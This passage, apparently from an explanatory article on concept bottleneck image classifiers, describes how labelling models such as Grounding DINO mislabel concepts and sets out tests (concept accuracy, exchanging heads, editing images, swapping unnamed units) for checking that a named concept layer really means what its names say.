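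None of the failures was visible with the trained heads. Grounding DINO, an object detector, often missed concepts that were present. Each picture shows one object with one shape, one colour and one texture, so a layer that marks most concepts as absent is right about most of them, but its output is still useless to the ideal head.

These plain shapes on white backgrounds are unlike the photographs the labelling models were trained on, which probably makes the failures worse than usual. On CUB, the errors of all three labelling models were also correlated with the features. But CUB's reference labels are human annotations, which Saralajew and colleagues found noisy, so some of the measured errors may be the annotators' mistakes.

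### Testing what a named layer means

High class accuracy can't show that the concept names are right, because random layers also achieve it. Concept accuracy is more informative if the photographs are labeled individually and are of the kind the network will classify. As with probes on late layers, measuring it within a single class is better still, such as within a species in which only the males have yellow bellies.

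Two further tests can detect problems that concept accuracy misses. The first feeds the layer's scores to a head trained on true concepts, and feeds true concepts to the model's own head. For species A and B, feeding true concepts to the model's own head reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, which shows that the head relied on the difference between scores of 0.6 and 0.9. The second test edits the pictures. Hiding a yellow belly should lower the yellow-belly score much more than hiding the head or a random area of the same size, and recolouring the belly should not change the beak score.

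Neither test can replace the other. A layer that recognises yellow-bellied species by their heads and gives them all a score of exactly 1 passes the exchange test but fails the edit test. The reverse is true of a layer that gives A 0.6 and B 0.9, and gives both 0 when the belly is hidden.

If a model also has unnamed units, researchers also need to measure how much those units affect its decisions. They can swap the units' values between pairs of images with the same concepts and count how often the predicted class changes. If it changes often, the named layer may account for little of the decision, even if all its concepts are correct.
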